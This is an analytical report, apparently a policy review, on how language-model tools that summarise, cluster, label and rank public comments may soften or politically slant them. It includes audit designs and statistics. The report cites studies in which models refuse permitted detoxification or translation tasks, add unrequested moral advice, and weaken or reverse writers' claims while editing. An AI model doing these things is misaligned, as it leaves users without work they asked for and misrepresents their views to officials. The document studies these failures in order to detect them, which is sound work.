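Several studies found more emotional language in people's writing after models edited it, which seems to contradict the audit. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. When people revised the same essays, the counts of these words typically changed by less than 5%.

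van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found a smaller increase of 14.4% in emotion words when GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved 300 personal stories. An older study with open models got different results in different languages. In Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, edited English arguments became more negative, while short German ones became more positive.

The task explains much of the difference. Improving an essay involves making it fuller or more persuasive, and vivid wording can help, while summarising requires shortening the text and usually means describing the writer's views in the third person. The original texts also differ in tone, as many of the news articles were angry, while student essays about cars are usually fairly calm.

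Models may also move both lively and dull text toward a middle style. In the browser audit, 78% of the most engaging articles got duller summaries, while 40% of the dullest got livelier ones. A summary of public comments could therefore weaken an angry comment and make a flat one sound more urgent.

The measures also differ. Abdulhai et al. and van Nuenen counted words from a fixed list, whereas the audit had a model judge how much anger a text expressed. Replacing "this scares me" with "this poses a grave threat to public safety" might add words from the list while making the text sound calmer.

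Editing also weakened claims and removed the writer's voice. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Similar edits to a public comment could turn "I live an hour from the nearest deputy" into "rural response times vary".

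In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. But participants chose how much to use it, and people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

Causal words such as "because" became less common in the edited personal stories. This is a problem for the argument that models can make lived experience easier for institutions to understand, since an agency has to answer the commenter's reasons. In van Nuenen's tests, asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%. It cut the increase in emotion words by about 55%, but the loss of first-person words by only about 10–15%. Models seem to be better at following instructions not to add things than instructions not to remove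 them.

Edits can also move opinions in one political direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning and voice. Among other shifts, the models made texts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. A shift towards gun control is more relevant to the gun docket than a general increase in emotion, because it could weaken comments from opponents of gun control while strengthening those from supporters.

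### Refusals, content filters and the missing causal evidence

Safety training is a plausible cause of softening, because it teaches models to be careful with hostile text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove abuse from hateful or offensive posts while keeping the meaning. Depending on the model and the dataset, about 3% to 32% of responses were refusals, including partial refusals in which the model did the task but added moral advice. In a summary of public comments, such advice would be a remark that no commenter made.

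Posts about political ideologies were 1.36 times as common among the refusals as in the full data. The ratio covers all ideologies together, so it does not show whether models refuse one side more. Swear words appeared in only about 20–60% of the refused posts, depending on the dataset, so rejecting profane comments in advance, as the EPA does, would still leave many refusals. Most public comments are milder than these posts, so refusals should be rarer in a real docket.

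*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports an older experiment in which the number of refusals differed significantly between users presented as liberal and users presented as conservative. That experiment varied the user, though, and a tool that summarizes comments has the same user for every comment.

Comments can also disappear during translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a safety-trained Llama 3 model declined to translate some abusive texts, which then never reached the next step of the analysis. A version trained further on translation refused less often in every language tested. An agency that translates Spanish comments before summarising them needs to count refusals at both steps.

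A content filter is separate software that checks text on its way into and out of a model. Microsoft says the filter on its Azure service, which runs OpenAI's models, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft trained and tested it in eight languages and advises customers to test it themselves. In the gun docket, it might block a comment from an opponent who writes "kill it", or from a supporter who describes a son's suicide. It is hard to guess which side would lose more comments. If the tool sends comments in batches, one blocked comment could stop the whole batch, so the tool should log every error and retry the comments one at a time.

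None of this shows that safety training or filters caused the softening in the browser summaries. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot identify the cause, and list system prompts, safety policies, model design and the interface as possibilities. Some of the softening could also come from ordinary compression, because a short report has little room for feeling. The translation experiment comes closer to testing a cause, but it concerns refusals, and additional training on translation changes more than a model's caution.

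Better evidence would come from giving one model the same comments and instructions before and after safety training, and comparing how forceful the summaries are. Few agencies could do this with a commercial model. But if the supplier lets them change the filter's settings, they can run the same comments under two settings and see which ones disappear.

### Comparing the losses on each side

An agency does not need to know the cause to check whether its tool softens both sides equally. It can rate the force of each comment's main claim before and after the tool restates it, on a scale such as this:

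- 4: a clear side, with specific reasons stated as certain;
- 3: a clear side, with specific but hedged reasons;
- 2: a clear side, with vague reasons;
- 1: a concern or suggestion, with no clear side;
- 0: no trace of the claim.

The angry comment about the ex would score 4, as would the version without the insult and the version with the calmer tone, because this scale measures only the claim. The weakened version would score 1 and the omitted one 0. The raters should score anger separately, since an agency may accept losing the anger but not the substance.

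For the gun docket, the tester could choose 40 comments from each side and have the tool restate them one by one. Supporters and opponents of the permit would then rate the originals and restatements in shuffled order. It helps to put the originals into the third person by hand, without insults, so that the raters cannot easily tell which texts came from the tool. Suppose the results are:

| Side | Force before | Force after | Average loss | Comments missing |
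|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Supporters | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The opponents lose 0.5 points more. If the losses on each side have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of this difference is √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.22. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The missing comments account for much of the gap between opponents and supporters. If all five originally scored 4, leaving them out reduces the average loss to 0.78 for opponents and 0.51 for supporters, and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The agency would then need to fix both the refusals and the wording of the restatements.

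Forceful comments also have more room to be softened, so the tester should compare comments that started with the same score. If a gap remains, mirrored comments can show whether it comes from how each side writes, as Xia and colleagues suggest for news. These comments take opposite stances but are equally angry and give matching reasons. If the tool softens the opponent's comment more than the supporter's, it is probably responding to the stance.

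A tester with thousands of comments can automate part of this with the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues, which uses classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit. Suppose the supporters' average falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the opponents' rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Both sides have moved toward the middle, but the opponents twice as far. The average change is (−0.10 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.05 toward the permit. The average change would be zero if the tool softened both sides equally.

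These scores reflect how confident the classifiers are about which side a text takes, so they are only a rough guide to how forceful it is. "I oppose the permit" and "people will die because of this permit" might both score close to 0. Tsirtsis and colleagues also left refusals out of their analysis, and their main results exclude edited posts that had switched sides. That made sense for their question, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. With a comment tool, no author checks the output, so the tester should count refusals and switched sides as failures and report them separately for each side.

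## Checking how comments are grouped, labelled and ranked

A tool can restate every comment without softening it and still mislead officials by how it sorts them. Many officials will see only a ranked list of themes with a count beside each one. Two complaints can rank high if the tool combines them into one theme, or low if it lists them separately.

### Clustering similar comments

One common method turns each comment, or each point within it, into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups similar vectors, and a language model reads examples from each group and gives the group a name.

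Software often measures how close two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose three comments against the gun permit had vectors of only two numbers each:

- "The $200 fee is too high": (1, 0)
- "Poor people will be priced out": (0.8, 0.6)
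- "Nobody should pay to use a right": (0.6, 0.8)

The second and third comments have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the algorithm joins them first. The fee comment has a similarity of 0.8 to one and 0.6 to the other, an average of 0.7. If the algorithm joins groups whose average similarity is at least 0.6, all three comments become one theme. If the minimum is 0.75, the fee comment remains a separate theme.

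*When Models Disagree* (2026) compared the labels that four models and a human annotator gave to public comments on a US rule. It used a threshold of 0.6, chosen so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" would count as the same concern but different concerns would not be merged.

Applying the same threshold to both sides can still treat them unequally. The three complaints above are all about money, so they may well merge. Supporters' points about suicide, domestic violence and police safety share fewer words and may stay separate. Opponents would then have fewer themes even if the software had no political lean.

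Vectors can also reflect a comment's topic more strongly than its stance. "Permits save lives" and "permits cost lives" might end up together under "safety". Consult avoids this by sorting comments by stance before it looks for topics, but a comment with the wrong stance label then goes into the other side's batch.

### Having a model propose the themes

The other method is to give the comments to a language model and have it list the themes. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, does this several times, shuffling the responses each time so that none is always first or last. It then merges the overlapping lists into one, with a title and description for each theme. After officials review the list, the models read every response again and assign it to the themes it mentions.

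CAT can also build separate lists for people who agreed and people who disagreed with a proposal in a multiple-choice question. This keeps opposing arguments apart, but one list could still be more detailed than the other.

The department also tried clustering, but preferred the model-only method as more consistent and easier to extend. Its published scores do not clearly favour either method. One clustering method found 81% of the themes that people had found, compared with 75% for CAT in its main blind test, though the two figures may come from different questions. Clustering uses a numerical threshold that a tester can see, whereas a model merges themes without a set threshold. CAT does record a written reason for each merge, so a tester can compare its reasons for the two sides.

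Both methods need a model to write the labels, and a label can favour one side even when the comments are grouped correctly. For example, "Reduces suicides" presents a supporter's prediction as a fact, while "Fears about cost" presents an opponent's objection as a feeling. "Would reduce suicides" and "Would cost too much" present both as claims. A label can also use one side's vocabulary, such as "gun safety".

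### How a merged theme changes the ranking

Suppose each of the 200 comments on the gun permit makes exactly one point, and the tool reads all of them correctly. It could still produce any of these lists:

| Rank | All points separate | Opponents' money complaints merged | Supporters' points merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suicide (34, for) | Cost (71, against) | Safety (80, for) |
| 2 | Fee (30, against) | Suicide (34, for) | Fee (30, against) |
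| 3 | Six-week wait (28, against) | Six-week wait (28, against) | Six-week wait (28, against) |
| 4 | Domestic violence (26, for) | Domestic violence (26, for) | Poor buyers (23, against) |
| 5 | Poor buyers (23, against) | Unfair refusals (21, against) | Unfair refusals (21, against) |
| 6 | Unfair refusals (21, against) | Police safety (20, for) | Paying for a right (18, against) |
| 7 | Police safety (20, for) | | |
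| 8 | Paying for a right (18, against) | | |

A minister who reads only the top line would see cost as the main issue in the middle list, and suicide or safety in the other two. Merging a side's points moves them up the ranking but leaves the minister with fewer distinct reasons. In the last list, for example, supporters have the top theme but appear to have only one argument.

No neutral level of detail can settle which list is right. Some of the older consultations that the Department for Transport used for testing had themes as broad as "Benefits (general)", where CAT found several specific benefits. A tester can at least check whether both sides get similar detail by dividing each side's number of comments by its number of themes. In the first list, this gives 24 comments per theme for opponents and about 27 for supporters. In the last, it gives 24 for opponents and 80 for supporters.

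Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On one transport question, the rank correlation between CAT's ordering of themes and people's ordering was only 0.51, where 1 means the same order. This was largely because two-thirds of the themes had almost equal counts. Printing the counts beside the ranks shows these near-ties.

### Misread stances and party names

The lists above assumed that the tool read every stance correctly. Real tools make mistakes, which may depend on how a comment sounds or who seems to have written it. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all three models tested on stance moved strong political judgements toward neutral. If a comment tool did this more often with angry comments, and one side was angrier, the tally would undercount that side.

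*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that emotional tone influenced the stance labels that older models assigned, and that their bias was relatively large on abortion, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a similar pattern in election news, where GPT and Llama models linked an article's tone to its politics but human labels showed no significant link. Training GPT on the human labels brought its results close to the human result.

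Accuracy also varies by subject. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested recent models as stance classifiers and found that 85% of their labels were correct on expanding environmental protection, but only 69% on law and order. An agency therefore cannot assume that a tool tested on a transport consultation will classify comments about guns as accurately.

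*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) is the most direct test of whether party names change how models label text. It repeated an experiment that two political scientists had carried out with ten human coders. The test used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Each statement had one version without a party and four that named the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party as the speaker. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

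Naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the chance of a negative label by 17.2. The People's Party had a smaller negative effect, which was significant in only some analyses. The human coders had reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to the two centrist parties.

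Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party names affect models more strongly than people, but this depends on the calculation. Using the original study's method, naming the Greens raised positive labels by 22 points for people and 45.6 for models. A simpler calculation, which does not adjust for differences between statements, gives 13.9 for models. Because every model labelled all five versions of each statement, 13.9 is probably closer to the actual change in labels. The evidence that models respond to more parties is therefore better than the evidence that they respond more strongly.

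A party name can be useful evidence of stance. *Language Models Learn Metadata* (2024) predicted the stance of political speeches with 80% accuracy from the party alone. A vague promise of an "objective" immigration policy may mean different things coming from the Greens and from the Freedom Party. The stance is usually clearer in public comments, so a commenter's party adds less information. The party would also suggest the wrong stance for a left-wing lawyer who opposes the gun permit.

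There appears to be no direct replication on newer models. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), the closest study, changed the politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences and found that the sentiment labels changed too, and that larger models showed more bias. This is a reason not to assume better models have solved the problem. An agency can check its own tool by labelling the same comments with and without party names.

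### Early tests on contested topics

Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small and colleagues ran pilot experiments with Anthropic's Claude and concluded that models could help moderate and summarise these conversations. The model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, which affected the quality of the results. Newer models can take in far more, so this limit matters less now.

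Polis groups participants by their votes rather than by the wording of their statements. An agency that collects votes can use them to check a model's themes. If people who agree with some statements in a theme consistently disagree with others in it, the model has probably merged opposing arguments.

Khan, Kegalle and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thematic Analysis*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on statements about Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated income checks to demand money from welfare recipients. They selected 17 statements, some from a speech by former prime minister Scott Morrison and others from victims of the scheme. The two models and two researchers each decided which of 11 themes applied to each statement.

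The models often agreed with the researchers on explicit themes such as mistrust. But Llama 2 hardly ever assigned "Denial of Personal Responsibility", a theme that requires the reader to doubt what the speaker says. Khan and colleagues later told newer models to "be sceptical" and to assign fewer themes. GPT-4 and Claude 3 then used some of the themes about as often as the researchers did, although their labels for individual statements varied more. The experiment was small, and because the models and the instructions changed together, it cannot show which change mattered.

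Taking public comments literally is usually safer. If an opponent says that the permit fee is unfair to poor buyers, the comment should go under that theme, even if an official suspects another motive. A model told to be sceptical might look for hidden motives more often on one side. Asking whether the commenters would accept the label is a simple way to catch this.

### What the British evaluations measured

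The evaluations of both British tools mainly tested whether they assigned responses to the right themes. They summarise accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a hunter's comment mentions the fee, the wait and background checks, but the tool assigns only the fee and the wait. Both assigned themes are correct, so precision is 1. The tool found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.8. The evaluations calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores.

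| Test | How people checked the themes | F1 | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | Corrected the tool's choices | 0.76 | None |
| Consult, disability benefits | Corrected the tool's choices | 0.816 | Disability |
| CAT, blind test | Chose themes without seeing the tool's choices | 0.75 | Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender, language |
| CAT, live consultations | Corrected the tool's choices | 0.93 | None |

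*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the responses between them and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60%. The evaluation describes the effect of their corrections on theme rankings as negligible, and themes generally moved by less than one place on average. On one question, however, the top two themes changed places, as the count for one fell from 318 responses to 250 and the count for the other rose from 277 to 329. On each of two other questions, one theme moved five places.

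Consult marked 47 responses as "Other", while the officials marked 793. They gave several reasons, including that the list had missed a theme and that they needed somewhere to put negative responses. If negative responses are more likely to fall outside the list, the tool could underrepresent opponents of a proposal even if its other labels are accurate. Makinson and colleagues did not measure this.

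Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a later, larger test on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. *Consult Evaluation* concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

That comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started from its choices. A reviewer who changed nothing counted as agreeing with Consult. If two reviewers each made one correction, and the corrections were different, they differed from each other by two corrections but each differed from Consult by only one. Reviewers could therefore disagree more with each other than with Consult even if all their corrections were right.

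CAT's blind test avoids this problem. People and the tool separately labelled about 9,100 responses, and the tool's F1 score was 0.75. Most questions in this test allowed a comparison with human agreement, and on those CAT agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Paid online workers wrote most of the responses, which may have made them easier to label than real ones. The tool scored 0.93 on 720 real responses when researchers corrected its labels. Some of the difference may come from the researchers' tendency to accept the labels they saw, but the questions and themes were also different.

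Mass campaigns need a separate check because their letters usually come from one side. In the benefits consultation, Consult initially scored 0.42 to 0.46 on campaign responses, slightly below the 0.48 that reviewers scored against each other. In a later round, it scored 0.86 against one reviewer. The evaluation does not explain the increase. If a tool were less accurate on the gun club's 45 letters, the extra errors would all affect opponents of the permit.

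The checks found little bias. In the benefits consultation, Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from those who did not. The Department for Transport compared scores on 3,612 responses and found that personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Accuracy was up to 3 points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents, but not consistently across questions. The department tested only how accurately CAT assigned responses to existing themes, not whether the themes CAT proposed were biased.

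Neither tool's evaluation compared accuracy by political view, or between supporters and opponents of a proposal, so a large gap could go unnoticed in an average. On the gun docket, for example, an F1 score of 0.76 could mean 0.70 for the 120 opponents and 0.85 for the 80 supporters. Agencies could check for such a gap without asking about anyone's politics, because many consultations already ask whether people agree with the proposal.

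Research on tweets shows that it is possible to compare errors by the politics of the tweet's author. *Stance Detection* (2023) found that two kinds of classifier disagreed slightly more often when the tweet's author was more conservative, though this does not show which classifier was wrong.

Even a perfect F1 score for both sides would not show that the themes were fair. The three lists for the gun permit all assign every comment correctly, so each would score 1. The confidence intervals that CAT prints beside each theme would not reveal a problem either, because they show how much the count might vary with a different sample of responses and leave out errors that the model makes consistently.

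### Auditing themes, labels and rankings

An audit should begin with the theme list, because every later count depends on it. The tester runs the tool several times on the original comments and on a mirrored set. The runs should use shuffled comments and the background text that the agency would normally supply. The tester then counts the themes for each side before officials edit the list, and again after their sign-off. Suppose the average counts before editing are:

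| Group | Themes when it opposes the permit | Themes when it supports the permit |
|---|---|---|
| The larger group, 120 comments | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| The smaller group, 80 comments | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Both groups get about two more themes when they support the permit. The number of comments and the matching arguments stay the same within each row, so group size does not explain the difference. The tester should then read the opponents' themes to see whether the tool combines arguments that it keeps separate for supporters. If it does, officials can split those themes or merge the matching supporters' themes.

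People from both sides should check the labels. Three supporters and three opponents could read each label with ten of its comments, then judge whether the commenters would accept the description and whether it presents a disputed claim as fact. The tester should report each side's answers separately and rewrite any label that most readers on either side reject.

A judge model is a poor substitute for people when checking labels. In *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026), a study of climate posts, a judge model rated descriptive theme labels lower than people did, probably because it relied more on words shared by the label and the text. Such a judge might approve the label "gun safety" because supporters of gun control use the phrase in their comments, although opponents would object to it.

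The same six raters can then check how the tool assigned comments to themes. They receive the final theme list and a random sample of comments from each side, and choose themes for each comment without seeing the tool's choices. They may also answer "none of the above". The tester calculates F1 and the share of "none of the above" answers for each side. A higher share for opponents would suggest that the list leaves out more of their arguments.

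The sample needs to be fairly large. The Department for Transport's results imply that F1 scores for single responses had a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 200 comments from each side, the standard error of the difference in mean F1 is 0.25 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.025, so the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. The gun docket has only 120 opponents and 80 supporters, so its interval would extend about 7 points either way.

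When raters disagree, the theme description may be too vague. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that clarifying vague instructions reduced disagreement among people and among capable models. The tester can also look for difficult comments by having several models label them and reading the ones that get different labels. *When Models Disagree* used this method to choose most of the 40 comments it studied closely. A model's own confidence is less useful for this, because CAT's models appeared almost certain even when reviewers thought they were wrong. The random sample is still necessary, since models that share a lean may make the same mistake.

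If a summary ranks themes by number of comments, the tester should build the ranking twice, once with related themes merged and once with them separate, following the same merging rule for both sides. If the top theme changes, the agency should show both rankings or list the themes without ranks.

Rankings by quality need their own test, because open reward models have scored left-leaning statements above matching right-leaning ones. The tester could give the tool 100 pairs of mirrored comments that both camps consider equally convincing, and ask which comment in each pair is more useful to the agency. Each pair should appear in both orders, with one point for a comment that wins both times and half a point for one that wins only once. If supporters' comments score 62 out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 52 to 72, which is evidence that the tool favours them because the whole interval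 is above 50. As with summaries, the test should also include proposals that the right supports.

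## Whether a model's lean score predicts slant in the task

A buyer can look up a model's political score in a few minutes, while a mirrored test of the gun docket takes far longer. The score would be a useful shortcut if it predicted slant in summaries. Nobody appears to have measured both lean and slant in the same models on the same issues, and the partial evidence is mixed, so for now a buyer needs the test.

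The argument for transfer has four steps:

1. The model has a political lean.
2. The lean is stable across formats, so it also exists when the model writes summaries.
3. The task leaves the model room for discretion.
4. The model uses that discretion in the direction of its lean.

All four conditions have to hold. For example, a left-leaning model could not slant a count of tick-box answers, because counting them requires no judgment.

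### How far to trust the lean score

Most chat models lean left on average, but a docket concerns one proposal, and a model's lean on that proposal may differ from its average. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers with people's answers, question by question. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models' biases did not consistently favour liberals or conservatives, which suggests that a lean score from a few questions may not apply to political questions in general.

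In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, varying the wording and the answer format. The largest Gemma model chose the left-wing side on 71% of the economic statements, where random answers would give 50%. Because it chose the right-wing side on the other 29%, a buyer could not tell from its total score which side it would take on a particular proposal.

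The direction of a lean is usually more stable than its size. When the Qwen models reasoned and wrote an answer before choosing an option, they scored about 1.9 points further left on the 20-point economic scale than when they chose directly. The comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models with the strongest lean also changed their answers most when the user's apparent politics changed, so a high score may partly reflect sensitivity to the user.

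Further training can make a model's published score obsolete. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that further training changed scores significantly, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training GPT-4.1 on 50 polished answers about workplace policy moved it left on unrelated subjects, about 90% as far as training it on 200 left-leaning answers about economics did. If a supplier has adapted a model for its own customers, the buyer needs a score for the adapted version.

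### How much room the task leaves

A model that processes public comments has little discretion when it labels a plainly stated stance and the most when it writes a summary. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied summaries for a different bias, the association of people's names with nationalities. Models that reworded their source more freely invented more facts that reflected this bias. A tool that quotes commenters should therefore be less likely to introduce slant than one that paraphrases them, though its choice of quotations could still be slanted.

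Instructions can also reduce the room for slant. When Kennedy and colleagues told five commercial models to lean right in their news summaries, the judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, classified between 32% and 83% of each model's summaries as right-leaning. When the models were told to be faithful, all five matched the original article's political label 41–44% of the time. Models that differ greatly in how well they write partisan text can therefore get similar results when told to be faithful.

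Those match rates are low mainly because the labels are hard to recover. Gemini's published agreement score implies that it labelled only about 47% of full articles correctly, so the summaries lost little that Gemini could detect. The rates also don't show whether the mismatches favoured one side.

### Whether the discretion follows the lean

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They took four copies of RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that labels text but does not write it, and trained each further on a different source, either left-wing news, right-wing news, left-wing Reddit forums or right-wing Reddit forums. They then trained every copy on the same examples of hate speech and misinformation, so that the copies differed only in their partisan training text.

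Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, but Feng and colleagues found differences when they separated the results by target. On hate speech against black people, the two left-trained copies averaged 89.9 and the two right-trained copies 88.4. On hate speech against white people, the left-trained copies averaged 85.7 and the right-trained copies 86.6. Feng and colleagues also report that right-trained copies did better on hate speech against men, but in their figures this held only for the copy trained on news, which scored highest. The copy trained on right-wing Reddit scored lowest.

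When detecting misinformation, copies trained on left-wing text were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones, and copies trained on right-wing text did the opposite. This is evidence that training on political text can affect how a model judges other people's writing. But most of the gaps in hate-speech detection were only a point or two, and partisan text differs in vocabulary and subject as well as politics. A copy trained on right-wing forums may have learned to treat certain insults as normal without acquiring any general lean.

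An earlier experiment on social bias found much less transfer. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also used RoBERTa, which they trained to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before this training, they changed the model's built-in associations by adding random noise, applying a bias-removal method, or skipping pretraining. The finished classifiers had nearly the same biases as those trained from the unaltered model. After the bias-removal method, for instance, the model still identified male surgeons correctly 1.3 times as often as female ones.

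Built-in bias and bias in the task correlated across occupations (0.43) and across the identity groups mentioned in comments (0.59). Steed and colleagues found that the examples used to train the classifiers explained most of this. A correlation between lean and slant could likewise have a common cause, so it would not prove that the lean carried over into the task. The result is less reassuring for comment tools such as Consult, which use a model without training it for the task, so no task-specific examples override what it learned earlier.

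Debevc and colleagues changed the lean of modern models by giving them political roles. Gemma 3 12B normally scored −2.7 on the economic scale, but a Marxist role moved it to −7.4 and a free-market role to 6.9. Similar roles had a modest effect on hate-speech detection. Across roles, the average probability of the label "hate" had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in any model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

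This result could miss a slant because it averages over all ten target groups. If a left-wing role made a model stricter about insults to Muslims and more lenient about insults to Christians, the two changes could cancel out. Without any role, all eight models were best at detecting hate speech against either LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and worst at detecting it against either women or black people. A left-wing lean does not seem to explain this pattern. The smallest Gemma model, which had no detectable lean, also showed it.

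In a second task, the models judged whether 30 debate topics were worded positively or negatively toward their subject. Assigning a left-wing role reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a right-wing role by about 11, while a centrist role reduced it by less than 3. The errors depended on the topic. But an assigned role only roughly approximates a model's own lean, and an agency would have no good reason to assign one.

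*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. Tam used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern in the numbers Llama 3.1 8B computes as it processes text that separated Republicans from Democrats. The pattern correctly ranked pairs of tweets, one from each party, about 94% of the time. Strengthening it in one direction or the other changed how the model completed sentences. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage in one case and "a nightmare for taxpayers" in the other.

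The pattern that distinguishes partisan text can therefore also influence what the model writes. But Tam changed the numbers deliberately and by a large amount, and did not test summaries. The mechanism might also help a summary. If a letter opposing the gun permit moves the model toward Republican language, the model may describe the objection in words the letter's writer would accept.

### The same models on different tasks

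Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models several tasks, and the results differed by task, which suggests that a model's lean does not carry over to all of them. The models' news summaries were nearly balanced, but their errors in labelling articles leaned right on elections and, except for GPT's, left on race. On immigration, GPT's errors leaned right and Gemini's leaned left, and on abortion no model's errors leaned clearly either way.

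Zhang and colleagues infer the models' politics from their mistakes. They conclude, for example, that Gemini is closer to the right because it recognises right-wing language best. Kennedy and colleagues similarly call Llama 3.1 left-wing because it labels articles too far right, reasoning that a left-wing reader sees the centre as right-wing. The same reasoning would make Qwen and DeepSeek left-wing on elections and right-wing on race. It seems more likely that the articles on these topics differ in how obvious their political slant is.

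The way Zhang and colleagues define errors may also create an apparent lean. They count a right-wing article labelled centrist as a leftward error, but don't count a left-wing article labelled centrist as a rightward one. If a model wrongly labelled 30 articles from each side as centrist and made no other mistakes, all of its counted errors would be leftward even though it had treated the sides equally. Gemini used the centrist label too often, especially on race, where its errors appeared to lean furthest left.

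Kennedy and colleagues compared labelling with writing more directly, and found that the best model at labelling was not the best at writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled articles most accurately, with 48% correct where guessing would give 33%. Grok 4 labelled 43% correctly but wrote the most recognisable partisan summaries. Gemini identified 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones.

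A drift toward the centre appeared in both tasks. Most of the models labelled too many articles as centrist, and Gemini labelled many of the partisan summaries as centrist. Gemini also overused that label when it rated articles, so some of the drift in the summaries may come from how Gemini judged them. Neither study gave its models a political questionnaire, so they can't show whether a published lean score predicts slant in these tasks.

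### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The closest available comparison combines two separate projects. Debevc and colleagues and the FairNews study by Huang and colleagues happened to test the same four Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Economic statements answered on the left-wing side | Left's share of news summaries, without the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 33% |
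| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 28% |

The models that answered further left wrote summaries that scored further right, with a correlation of −0.84. If a model's lean carried over to its summaries, the correlation would be positive. With only four models, the 95% interval runs from about −1.00 to 0.63, so a fairly strong positive relationship remains possible. Model size could also explain the pattern if larger models answer questionnaires more consistently and write summaries that the FairNews classifier tends to mark as right-wing.

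The evidence from Llama is similar but weaker. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B moved markedly toward the left-libertarian corner of the Compass. In FairNews, summaries by a later 70B version, Llama 3.3, tilted right, slightly more than those by the 8B model. The recent Compass studies used Qwen 3, while FairNews used Qwen2.5. Aldahoul and colleagues placed a Qwen 2.5 model close to strong Democrats, but three of the five Qwen2.5 models in FairNews were within two points of an even split.

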